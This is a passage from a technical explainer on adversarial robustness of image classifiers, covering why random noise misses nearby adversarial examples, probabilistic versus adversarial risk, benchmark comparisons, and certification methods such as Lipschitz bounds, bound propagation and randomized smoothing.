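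The required number of inputs can also be very large. It must be at least a constant times (qP)^(3/2), where P is the product of the hidden layers' widths after adding one to each. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units and q = 1, that is about a billion times the constant.

The theorem also doesn't show that most inputs are vulnerable. With nine hidden units in one layer, a million inputs and a constant of 1, it guarantees 1,000 unstable inputs, or 0.1%, and this share shrinks as the dataset grows. The guarantee for the stable alternative is also tiny. With 50,000 inputs in each of the training and validation sets, an allowed failure probability of 5% and a constant of 1, the boxes extend only 10⁻²⁴ from each input.

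Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, give a more quantitative link between size and stability. They define a classifier's stability as the average l2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. Their theorem assumes that the inputs are strongly concentrated and that the labels are noisy, so that no available classifier can have an error rate of zero. If a classifier nevertheless fits its m training examples clearly better than the best possible error rate, then, for large n,

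stability < constant × √(p/(mn)).

Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers the learner can choose from. It is roughly proportional to the number of weights and must be at least m. In the theorem, the inputs are scaled so that their typical length does not grow with n.

A stable classifier changes slowly across the input space, so on concentrated data it has little freedom to match random labels. Fitting them therefore requires a very large set of classifiers to choose from. If a network has about as many weights as training examples, the average distance from an input to its decision boundary is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the input dimension. This is the same scale as for a random hyperplane. Keeping this distance from shrinking as n grows takes about mn weights, where m is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million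 weights, up to a constant.

That number may be far too high for photographs. Von Berg and colleagues note that if the data lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, the dimension of that surface can replace n. Salvatore and colleagues estimate about 20 dimensions for photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class, which would reduce the requirement to about a million weights. The estimates of how slowly error sets can grow in real datasets also suggest that images are much less concentrated than the theorem assumes.

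In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues trained networks of increasing width until they fitted at least 99% of the training data. The average distance to the boundary generally rose with width and then levelled off. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the results are weak evidence about the best image classifiers. Even where the theorem applies, a network needs enough weights to be stable, but having them does not guarantee stability. Frei and colleagues' result that gradient training leads to a fragile network holds for two-layer networks of any width, including those with far more than mn weights.

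## Why does random noise miss adversarial examples that are close by?

Random noise misses nearby adversarial examples because, in thousands of dimensions, almost none of its length is in the direction of the decision boundary. Noise hardly ever crosses the boundary, even if half of all possible inputs lie beyond it. So when random noise fails to find adversarial examples, this is no evidence that they lie in small, scattered pockets.

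### A flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance ε. The noise moves the input to a random point in a ball of radius δ around it. If the first axis points straight at the boundary, the label changes exactly when the first of the noise's n coordinates exceeds ε, whatever the others are.

To find how often this happens, cut the ball into slices perpendicular to the first axis. The slice at height s is a ball with one dimension fewer and radius √(δ² − s²), so its volume is proportional to

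(1 − s²/δ²)^((n−1)/2).

For large n this is nearly a bell curve with standard deviation δ/√n, or δ/55 at CIFAR-10 size (n = 3,072). If the noise is five times as long as the distance ε to the boundary, one standard deviation is only 0.09ε, so the noise must go more than 11 standard deviations toward the boundary to cross it. Adding up the slices beyond ε gives a probability of about 2 in 10²⁹. A computer testing a billion noisy copies every second since the Big Bang would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one with a different label.

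Sutton and colleagues give a simpler upper bound:

Pr[noise crosses the boundary] ≤ ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The bound holds because the part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(δ² − ε²), centred on the nearest boundary point. For δ = 5ε, the bound is 3 in 10²⁸. It shrinks exponentially as n grows, for a fixed ratio of δ to ε.

Random noise is just as unlikely to undo an attack. If an attack overshoots a flat decision boundary by a fifth of its own length, adding random noise of the same length as the attack restores the original label with probability 2 in 10²⁹.

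### A gap that grows with the square root of the dimension

In 2015, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* compared noise with attacks by dividing the length of the longest random noise that flips a label at most, say, 1% of the time by the length of the shortest change that flips it. For any linear classifier on n-dimensional inputs, this ratio is between two constant multiples of √n. With the 1% threshold, it is close to √n/2.33 in high dimension, which is 12 for MNIST, 24 for CIFAR-10 and 167 for ImageNet.

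Experiments in the same paper agree closely. They used support vector machines, classifiers trained to keep the boundary far from the training examples. A linear machine separated CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from cars, with every image scaled to length 1. The average attack had length 0.04 and the average noise limit was 0.94, about 24 times as long. For MNIST fours and fives, these lengths were 0.08 and 0.97, a ratio of 12. Machines with quadratic and cubic boundaries had ratios of 22 to 24 on CIFAR-10 and about 11 on MNIST.

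Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the theorem to curved boundaries. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, taken at the point where this ball is smallest. If the radius is large enough, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is about √n times the shortest distance. This condition is strict: for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, the radius must be at least 15,000 times the shortest distance to the boundary. They still found the predicted ratio accurate for the neural networks they tested.

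An attacker might instead search for the best change among combinations of m random directions in an n-dimensional input space. The shortest successful change is then about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. With m = 31 and n = 3,072, it is only about ten times as long, so even this limited search finds much shorter successful changes than random noise does.

### Noise tests on trained networks

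Sutton and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the network's loss grew fastest and tried perturbations of 256 evenly spaced lengths from 0 to 5 in that direction. They took the shortest length that changed the label as the size of the attack. They then tested 2,000 random perturbations of the image, drawn from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that size, and counted the network as fooled on that image if any of them changed the label.

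The results are medians over nine of the class pairs. The networks labelled 95.8% of test images correctly, and the attack worked on 90% of those. The table shows how many of these attackable images the networks mislabelled when noise was added, next to the chance that a single perturbation would cross a flat boundary at the distance of the attack. The last column shows how many times the distance to a flat boundary the attack's length would have to be for 2,000 perturbations to have an even chance of crossing that boundary.

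| Noise size, relative to the attack | Chance per perturbation, flat boundary | Test images fooled | Excess length needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.06% | 16 times |
| 2 | about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 0.17% | 8 times |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 2.6% | 3.3 times |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 41% | 1.6 times |

For one picture of a cat, the attack had length 1.94. Noise ten times as long (19.4, about a third of the diagonal of the cube) changed some colour values by more than the whole range from 0 to 1, yet the network still classified 96% of the noisy copies as a cat.

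Results on other small images were similar. Noise five times the size of the attack fooled the classifier on 13% of the attackable images in Fashion MNIST and 5% in a set of German traffic signs. At ten times the size, the figures rose to 57% and 36%.

For the two ImageNet networks described at the start, the rate was below 3% for noise ten times the attack's size, and smaller noise worked on almost none of the attackable images. The direction of this difference fits the theory, because ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions.

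Sutton and colleagues also prove that high accuracy, widespread vulnerability and resistance to noise can occur together. In their simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1 and the classifier picks the nearer centre. Suppose the centres are 0.2 apart in 3,072 dimensions and inputs are uniform within each ball. The balls overlap heavily, but nearly all of their volume lies close to the flat slice through the centre, so a typical input is about 0.1 from the boundary. The theorems then give these limits:

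- The classifier mislabels at most one input in ten million.
- At most one input in ten million is safe from every change of length 0.2.
- A random change of up to that length leads to a wrong label at most about twice in 100,000 tries.

All three shares shrink exponentially with the dimension. This classifier would suit anyone whose goal allows rare failures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a linear regression problem in which the penalty for adopting that weaker goal vanishes as the dimension grows.

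A more general version of the theorem allows the boundary to rise and fall around a flat surface, as long as its slope is limited. Steep slopes weaken the bound, because noise that moves an input sideways can then bring it closer to the boundary. If the noise is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the slope must stay below about 0.1 for the bound to be useful.

### Curved boundaries or overlong attacks

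If the decision boundary were flat and lay at the attack's distance, 2,000 random perturbations ten times the attack's size should fool 0.003% of CIFAR-10 images. They fooled 41%, so either the boundaries are curved or the attacks were larger than necessary.

A slight curve in the boundary would be enough for random noise to cross it sometimes. Suppose the boundary curves around the image like a sphere of radius R. Noise of length δ moves the input mostly parallel to the boundary, which brings it closer to the sphere by about δ²/(2R). If R is 130 times the distance to the boundary, noise at ten times that distance closes 38% of the gap, and there is about an even chance that at least one of the 2,000 perturbations crosses. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of the ordinary networks they studied curved this way on average, but they measured the curvature only among the 50 directions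 in which the boundary was closest.

Some of the attacks were certainly longer than necessary. If an attack is the shortest possible, no noise of the same length or less can change the label, yet such noise changed the label of at least one test image in six of the nine class pairs. One reason is that Sutton and colleagues tried lengths about 0.02 apart, so an image 0.001 from the boundary would have a recorded attack of 0.02, twenty times the necessary length. The direction in which the loss grows fastest at the image also may not lead to the nearest part of the boundary. Sutton and colleagues describe their attack size as only an upper bound on the distance.

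Two of the example images suggest how far the attacks might exceed the minimum length needed. Noise ten times the size of the attack changed the cat's label in 83 of 2,000 tries and the aeroplane's in 4. If the decision boundaries were flat, these rates would place them about 0.61 from the cat and 0.20 from the aeroplane. The attacks had lengths of 1.94 and 0.39, so they would have been about three times the minimum for the cat and twice the minimum for the aeroplane.

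A stronger attack removes most of the discrepancy in similar experiments. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added normally distributed noise to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and found the level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies. At that level, a flat boundary would be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the original image. They searched for the nearest mistake with an attack that recomputes its direction at every step, and typically found it at roughly the predicted distance. The prediction was least accurate for their adversarially trained network, where the attack found mistakes farther away than predicted.

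Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from the noisy copies themselves to the nearest mistake. These copies follow a normal distribution by construction, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality puts an upper limit on their typical distance, whatever the distribution of photographs. The distances for all five networks were close to that limit.

Overlong attacks therefore probably explain most of the excess on CIFAR-10, although curvature may contribute and the two teams used different networks. On ImageNet, the attack would have to be about 11 times too long for noise at ten times its size to have an even chance. That is plausible mainly for images almost on the boundary, where the spacing of 0.02 matters most. Repeating the noise test with lengths from a multi-step attack would help separate the two explanations.

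### When noise does reveal the weakness

Sutton and colleagues also construct a case in which noise keeps causing mistakes however high the dimension. They cut a ball of radius 1 in half and give each half its own label. The classifier labels every input correctly, and its boundary is the flat cut. Most of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so the typical distance from an input to the cut shrinks like 1/√n as the dimension n grows. Noise of a fixed length δ moves an input towards or away from the cut by a typical distance that is also proportional to 1/√n, so the ratio of the two distances stays roughly constant. For large n, the chance that noise changes the classifier's label is close to arctan(δ)/π, which is 25% for δ = 1 and 3% for δ = 0.1.

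If the two halves are moved apart, random noise again misses the weakness. When each flat face is 0.1 from the boundary, noise of length 1 flips fewer than 5 in 100 million labels for inputs with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 images. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests miss the vulnerability because there is a gap between typical inputs and the boundary.

The example is consistent with the calculation for a flat boundary, where the chance of crossing depends on √n × ε/δ. If the noise length δ is a fixed multiple of the distance ε to the boundary, √n × ε/δ grows with n and the noise misses. In the two half-balls, ε shrinks like 1/√n while δ stays fixed, so the noise grows longer relative to the shortest attack. At the dimension of CIFAR-10, noise of length 1 is about 80 times the median distance to the cut.

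The random hyperplane discussed earlier behaves the same way, and noise with the same norm as the image flips the label in a quarter of cases.

### Training with noise

If noise hardly ever crosses the boundary, adding it to training images should give a network little information about nearby adversarial examples. Sutton and colleagues tested this on the nine CIFAR-10 class pairs by adding a new random number to every colour value each time an image appeared in training. The table gives medians for the test images, calculated from their results for each pair.

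| Range of added values | Accuracy without noise | Correctly labelled images that are attackable | Average l2 length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.83 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 0.59 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 88.8% | 98.0% | 0.77 |
| −1 to 1 | 84.0% | 97.1% | 1.05 |

Only the heaviest noise made the typical attack longer, and it also lowered accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. Sutton and colleagues point out that even this gain may be partly an artifact, because they measured attacks only on correctly labelled images, and the images that the less accurate networks got wrong may have been those closest to the boundary. The rise in the share of attackable images is not firm evidence that noise did harm either, because an attack that follows a single direction can miss adversarial examples in one network and find them in another.

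Ford and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using a multi-step attack. Training with Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though adversarial training worked better on CIFAR-10, where they could compare the two. Their noise was heavy enough to cause mistakes in an ordinary network, so training on it could push the decision boundary away from the images. But networks do not learn to handle such noise perfectly. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

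More data might close that gap. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task to approximate training on unlimited data. Adding Gaussian noise during training removed roughly 90% of adversarial errors. The remaining errors tended to lie near the true class boundary, where people also find the task difficult.

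## Should a measure of robustness ignore attacks that have probability zero?

For neural networks, ignoring attacks that have probability zero makes almost no difference to a measure of robustness. Ignoring attacks that are merely improbable matters much more. Random noise hardly ever produces the adversarial examples near an image, so a measure that counts only the errors caused by random noise can rate a fragile network as robust.

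### How a null set changes the risk

Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed in the cube and the correct label is always "cat". A classifier that always answers "cat" has an ordinary risk, or probability of mislabeling a random input, of zero. Its adversarial risk is also zero, however far an attack may move the input.

If we change the classifier's answer to "dog" at the points whose coordinates are all rational, the ordinary risk is still zero, because these points form a null set. But they are also dense, so every input is vulnerable and the adversarial risk is 1 at every positive distance. Tanay and Griffin's classifier, which swaps the labels on the rationals, behaves the same way.

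At a fixed distance, finitely many mistakes are enough, as in the earlier example of a classifier that errs only at multiples of 0.01.

Two classifiers that agree almost everywhere have the same ordinary risk but can have completely different adversarial risks. As a result, the adversarial risk may not be well defined, and there may be no classifier that minimises it.

### Do the vulnerable inputs have a probability?

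Adversarial risk is the probability of a set of inputs, but probability theory does not give every set a probability. It usually starts by defining probabilities for Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by countable operations. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel set whose ε-neighbourhood is not Borel. The set of a classifier's vulnerable inputs could therefore have no defined probability, even if each of its decision regions has one.

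The remedy is to count slightly more sets as measurable. In n-dimensional space, the ε-neighbourhood of a set includes every point less than ε from the set and excludes every point more than ε from it, so only points at a distance of exactly ε are in doubt. Each of these points touches a ball of points that are closer than ε to the set. Pydi and Jog use this to show that the points at exactly ε form a nowhere dense null set. The neighbourhood therefore has a well-defined Lebesgue measure, and if inputs have a density, it does not matter whether the attacker may move a distance of exactly ε.

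In *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) correct two errors in their own conference paper, one of which concerned the measurability of neighbourhoods in general spaces.

This problem does not arise for neural networks. Because their scores are continuous, each decision region in the cube is a countable union of closed sets, and so is its ε-neighbourhood.

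### Is there a best robust classifier?

A best robust classifier is one with the lowest possible adversarial risk at distance ε. Without an attacker, the best classifier gives each input its most likely label. Awasthi and colleagues point out that this rule no longer works when there is an attacker, because the loss at one input depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout the ball around it.

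A best classifier might not exist, because a sequence of classifiers could have risks that approach an infimum no classifier attains. A natural proof that one exists would take the limit of such a sequence. But this kind of limit determines the labels only up to a null set, and changing the labels on a null set can change the adversarial risk from 0 to 1.

One approach is to remove stray labels. Suppose a classifier labels x "dog", but every ball of radius ε that contains x also contains a point labelled "cat". Relabelling x as "cat" cannot make any new input vulnerable, because every input within ε of x already has a "cat" point within ε of it. Awasthi and colleagues prove that relabelling all such points together never increases the adversarial risk. In the example above, this relabelling turns every "dog" point back into "cat".

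They show that, under general conditions, a best robust classifier exists, and that for at least one such classifier, every input lies in some ball of radius ε whose points all have the same label. The input need not be at the centre of that ball, so it can still be vulnerable.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove a similar result for an attacker who must move each point by less than ε. For Euclidean distance, they also show that at least one classifier with the lowest adversarial risk has a smooth boundary.

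However, there can be more than one best classifier. In one of their examples, the data are the four corners of a square with sides of length 2ε, and opposite corners share a label. Any classifier that is right throughout the open balls of radius ε around the corners has an adversarial risk of zero. No attack can reach the gaps between the balls, so the classifier can label the gaps in any way, even with a dense set of stray points.

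Pydi and Jog treat the problem as a game in which the attacker moves the inputs of two classes by up to ε and the classifier chooses the decision regions. They prove that the game has an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The lowest adversarial risk equals the lowest ordinary error rate any classifier could achieve on the inputs as the attacker moves them at equilibrium.

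The best classifier in these theorems can be any measurable classifier. The theorems do not show that a network of a given size can represent it, or that training would find it.

### The essential supremum

Adversarial risk uses the supremum of the loss, which is the worst value anywhere in the ball around an input. The essential supremum ignores null sets:

ess sup f = the smallest t such that f is greater than t only on a null set.

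If a mistake has loss 1 and a correct label has loss 0, the essential supremum is 1 when the mistakes in the ball have positive measure and 0 otherwise. By this standard, the classifier that assigns "dog" to the rational points again has zero risk.

The result of ignoring null sets of attacks depends on the measure used to define them. Bungert and colleagues show that the data distribution can be a poor choice. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, −1 with label 0 and 1 with label 1, and the attacker can move each point by almost 1.5. Both points can then reach the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, so whichever label a classifier gives there, at least one of them is vulnerable and the adversarial risk is at least one half. But every set that contains neither −1 nor 1 is null under the data distribution, so the essential supremum ignores everything between the two points. A classifier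 that changes its label at 0 then has a risk of zero.

Bungert and colleagues prove that the lowest possible risk is the same under both definitions if the reference measure meets three conditions:

- every set that is null under this measure has probability zero under the data distribution;
- the measure gives positive weight to every ball around any point within ε of the data;
- near almost every point, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies its measure by a bounded factor.

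Lebesgue measure meets all three whenever the data have a density.

The proof repairs any classifier by changing it only on a null set. If almost all of the open ball around a data point has one label, the whole ball gets that label. No point can receive two different labels, because overlapping open balls share a region of positive measure. For the repaired classifier, the supremum and the essential supremum agree at every data point. The construction fails for closed balls, which can touch at a single point that would need both labels.

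The theorem is about the lowest risk, so a particular classifier can still have an essential risk of 0 and an adversarial risk of 1. Neural networks don't need to be changed to remove this gap, except possibly at points where labels tie, because their other mistakes fill regions of positive volume, which the essential supremum counts.

Digital images are the exception to this reassuring result. An attacker who uploads a file can use only images that a computer can store, and all of these images together have zero volume. The appropriate measure here counts storable images, so each one that the classifier gets wrong has positive measure.

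### Ignoring small volumes

In 2022, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed training networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. They choose a distribution of random perturbations δ and a tolerance ρ. An input x with correct label y fails if

Pr over δ [ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ.

A tolerance of zero gives the essential supremum. Any larger tolerance also ignores mistakes of positive volume.

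Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and they argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of this loss. In high-dimensional settings that they analyse, a probabilistically robust classifier can be as accurate as the best ordinary one. Probabilistic robustness is also much easier to achieve. With a flat boundary, images the size of those in CIFAR-10 and a tolerance of 1%, an input can be about 24 times closer to the boundary than adversarial robustness allows.

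A small share of the volume can still include almost every distance from the image. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with 99.85% of the radius of a larger ball has only 1% of the larger ball's volume. A classifier could therefore mislabel an image and every altered version within 99.85% of the allowed distance, and the image would still pass at a tolerance of 1%.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *It Begins with a Boundary* that the original definition can give a misclassified input a loss of zero if most of its perturbations have the correct label. In their version, an input fails if the classifier mislabels it or too many of its perturbations. An input that passes must therefore be correctly labelled itself, but mistakes can still fill nearly all the rest of the smaller ball.

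They also found that the sharp cut-off at ρ makes it hard to prove that a best classifier exists. Their proof works if the penalty rises in proportion to the share of wrongly labelled perturbations until that share reaches ρ, and then stays constant. With the sharp cut-off, they could prove existence only for classifiers that can output values between the two labels.

### What the two kinds of training achieve

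Robey and colleagues reported that their training method beat every alternative by six percentage points on CIFAR-10 when they required 99% of perturbations to be harmless. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison of 229 networks on seven datasets, was less favourable. The table gives its results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 per colour value, close to the usual limit of 8/255. An image passes if at least 99% of these changes leave its label correct. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

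| Training | Correct without noise | Share of those that pass | Correct and pass | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial, aimed at large regions of error | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 44.0% |

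The ordinary network passes the probabilistic test on about 90% of the images it labels correctly, but attacks succeed against it on every image.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", while training for probabilistic robustness does little against attacks. The table clearly supports the second claim, but the first depends on counting only images that the network already labels correctly. They exclude misclassified images deliberately, and criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including them, because repeating a wrong label should not count as robustness. But excluding them also hides the accuracy lost through adversarial training. As a share of all images, the noise-trained network's score is the highest at this noise level, and even the ordinary network's score is higher than that of either adversarially trained network.

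Adversarial training does better under heavier noise. When each value can change by up to 0.12, on average 47% of changes are harmless for the ordinary network, 70% for the noise-trained one and 95% for the one with standard adversarial training. This lead outweighs the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy.

The last row of the table describes a 2025 method that looks for the adversarial example with the largest region of misclassified inputs around it and trains on that example. The method loses less accuracy than standard adversarial training and is almost as robust to attack, but each pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for standard adversarial training.

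Improving probabilistic robustness can reduce accuracy under attack. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on adversarial examples but give less weight to those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, at the heaviest noise they tested, this raised probabilistic robustness from 77.0% under standard adversarial training to 80.6%, but accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, probabilistic robustness rose from 59.0% to 67.1% and accuracy under attack fell from 24.0% to 17.3%. They attribute the lower accuracy under attack to no longer concentrating on the worst case, which is the case an attacker looks for.

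### Random errors and deliberate attacks

Probabilistic robustness is the right measure if nobody chooses the perturbation. Sensor noise, for example, is not chosen to make a network fail, so all that matters is how often it causes a mistake. Requiring correct labels under every possible perturbation could then reduce accuracy to prevent failures that would never occur.

The tolerance still has to suit the use. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second with fresh noise in each, a tolerance of 1% allows a mistake about every three seconds, and one in a million allows a mistake about every nine hours. *Get Global Guarantees* objects that the tolerance is an extra number that must be justified. It also objects that sampling cannot establish with certainty whether an input meets the tolerance, so a tester must choose a confidence level as well. Showing with 95% confidence that an input meets a tolerance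 of one in a million takes about three million random trials without a mistake.

The argument from rarity fails against a deliberate attacker. Someone who can only try random changes is no more likely to cause a mistake than noise is, but someone who follows the gradient can cause one every time. The zeros in the table show that this works even when the mistakes occupy very little volume. Adversarial risk is the right measure for this kind of attacker, because a single mistake within reach is enough.

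Some attackers choose an input but can't produce it exactly. For example, an attacker might place a printed picture in front of a camera, which adds noise. If that noise has a density, the recorded image has probability zero of landing in any particular null set, so ignoring such sets, as the essential supremum does, is right for this attacker. Mistakes that fill a small positive volume still matter, because the attack works if they are common around the picture the attacker aims for, even if they are extremely rare around the original. Probabilistic robustness measures only how common they are around the original, so it can miss this threat too.

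## How does a certificate rule out attacks that sampling cannot find?

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every point within a stated distance of an input. The proof uses what is known about the classifier to limit how much its output can change anywhere within that distance, so it rules out attacks there without searching for them. Random tests can miss an attack because they check only finitely many of those points.

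A single point in the ball with a different label would make a certificate false, whether such points fill half the ball or form a null set. The classifier that mislabels every rational number therefore has no certificate at any input. A classifier that errs only at the multiples of 0.01 also errs on a null set, but at the input 0.004 it has a certificate for every distance below 0.004, because the nearest mistake is at 0.

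### What a certificate proves

Pal and colleagues point out an apparent conflict. Researchers have built classifiers with certificates for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while others have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable under general conditions. Those theorems assume that the data are spread out, and they concern the share of inputs that are vulnerable. They therefore limit how many inputs can have a certificate, but they do not rule one out for any particular input.

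The earlier example applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to normally distributed inputs with an error rate of 1%, and showed that 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of an error. If we count only inputs whose true label is constant within that distance, at most 1% can have both a correct label and a certificate for 4.65. At a distance of 1, the inequality places only 9% of inputs near an error, so the other 91% could still have certificates.

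A certificate proves only that a label is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that a network can be confidently wrong about an image and certified to stay wrong throughout the ball. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that an adversarial example can also have a certificate, so a certificate does not show that an image is unaltered. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search.

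The certified distance around an adversarial example must be smaller than its distance to the original image, because the classifier gives the original a different label. So if attackers can move an image by at most ε, a certificate for distance ε proves that no attack has changed the image's label, even if someone has altered the image.

Brau and colleagues explain that a network can be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence of an attack. A linear classifier can have the opposite problem, because an input's exact distance to the boundary is easy to calculate but may be tiny.

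### Dividing the lead by the steepest slope

The simplest method uses the limit L, introduced earlier, on how far a network can stretch l2 distances. Mathematicians call such a network L-Lipschitz. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, so the label cannot change at any distance below

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

If a network with L = 1 gives an image scores of 3.0 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "ship", the lead is 1.4, and no change to the image shorter than 1.4/√2, or about 0.99, can alter the label. For another label to win at a point 0.5 away, the lead would have to shrink about twice as fast as the limit allows. The certificate therefore rules out pockets of adversarial examples of any size within that 0.99 radius, including single points.

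Every standard layer except attention has a finite L. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the layers' L values for AlexNet, but this product is usually far higher than the true L of the whole network. Suppose one layer takes two numbers, doubles the first and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can double a distance, so each has an L of 2 and the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true L is 1.

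Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase distances, so L is at most 1. One way is to use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained ImageNet networks of this general kind with one to two billion weights.

A small L is not enough, because dividing all the scores by 1,000 divides both L and the lead by 1,000 and leaves the certificate unchanged. Training must also produce large leads. After such training, a certificate takes no more computation than running the network once.

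The certified distance is usually shorter than the true distance to the boundary, because the gap between the scores rarely closes at the maximum rate all the way there. Brau and colleagues describe two-label networks designed so that the gap changes at exactly that rate, which makes the two distances equal.

### Following a whole box through the network

A single limit on the slope must hold everywhere, even far from the image in question. Bound propagation instead calculates limits for one region, usually the box of all inputs that an l-infinity attacker can reach. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading program of this type. The program tries to prove that F(x) > 0 for every x in the box, where F can be one label's lead over another.

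A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the steps. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), F = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The original input is (0, 0), where F = 2.5, and an attacker can set each input anywhere between −1 and 1.

The crudest approach passes a range of values through each layer. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2. F is therefore at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is too low to rule out an attack. The bound is this low because it assumes h₁ and h₂ can both be 2 for the same input, but h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ only when x₂ = −1.

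Linear bounds account for such connections. For t between −2 and 2, ReLU(t) never rises above the line (t + 2)/2, so h₁ is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x₂ and gives F ≥ 0.5 − x₁. The lowest value of this bound in the box is −0.5, which is closer to the true minimum but still inconclusive.

The next step is branching, which treats the on and off states of a ReLU unit as separate cases:

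- If h₁ is off, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so F is at least 0.5.
- If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, then h₁ is at most 2, so F is again at least 0.5.
- If both are on, then h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2, and F is at least 0.5.

These cases cover the whole box, so the label cannot change anywhere in it. The bound is exact, since F = 0.5 at the corner (1, 1). If the formula for F began with 1.5 instead of 2.5, F would be −0.5 at that corner, which would then be an adversarial example.

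Bound propagation without branching never certifies a false claim, but it often returns "unknown", as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. With branching and unlimited time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, but each undecided unit can double the number of cases to check. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

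Alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. It also uses the condition that defines each case, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 when h₁ is off. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that without this information, fixing a unit's state may not improve the bounds.

The program placed first in a contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest awarded 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducted 150 for a wrong answer.

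Rounding leaves a small gap in such proofs. Many verification methods treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round each result, and different software may round differently. The contest's organisers reran each claimed counterexample in one fixed version of standard software. If the output missed the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earned full points but did not count as refuting another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases independently of the software. The example's lead of 0.5 is far too large for ordinary rounding to reverse in such a small network.

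### Turning votes into a distance

Randomized smoothing needs no information about a network's layers or weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts with any classifier f and uses it to define a new classifier g. To make noisy copies of an input, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value, and g gives the input the label that f gives most often to these copies. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used the method as a certified defence, but with a weaker guarantee.

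Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the winning label. If p is more than one half, g gives that label to every input at a distance from x of less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. The full theorem also uses the runner-up's share of the votes, which can increase the distance when there are more than two labels.

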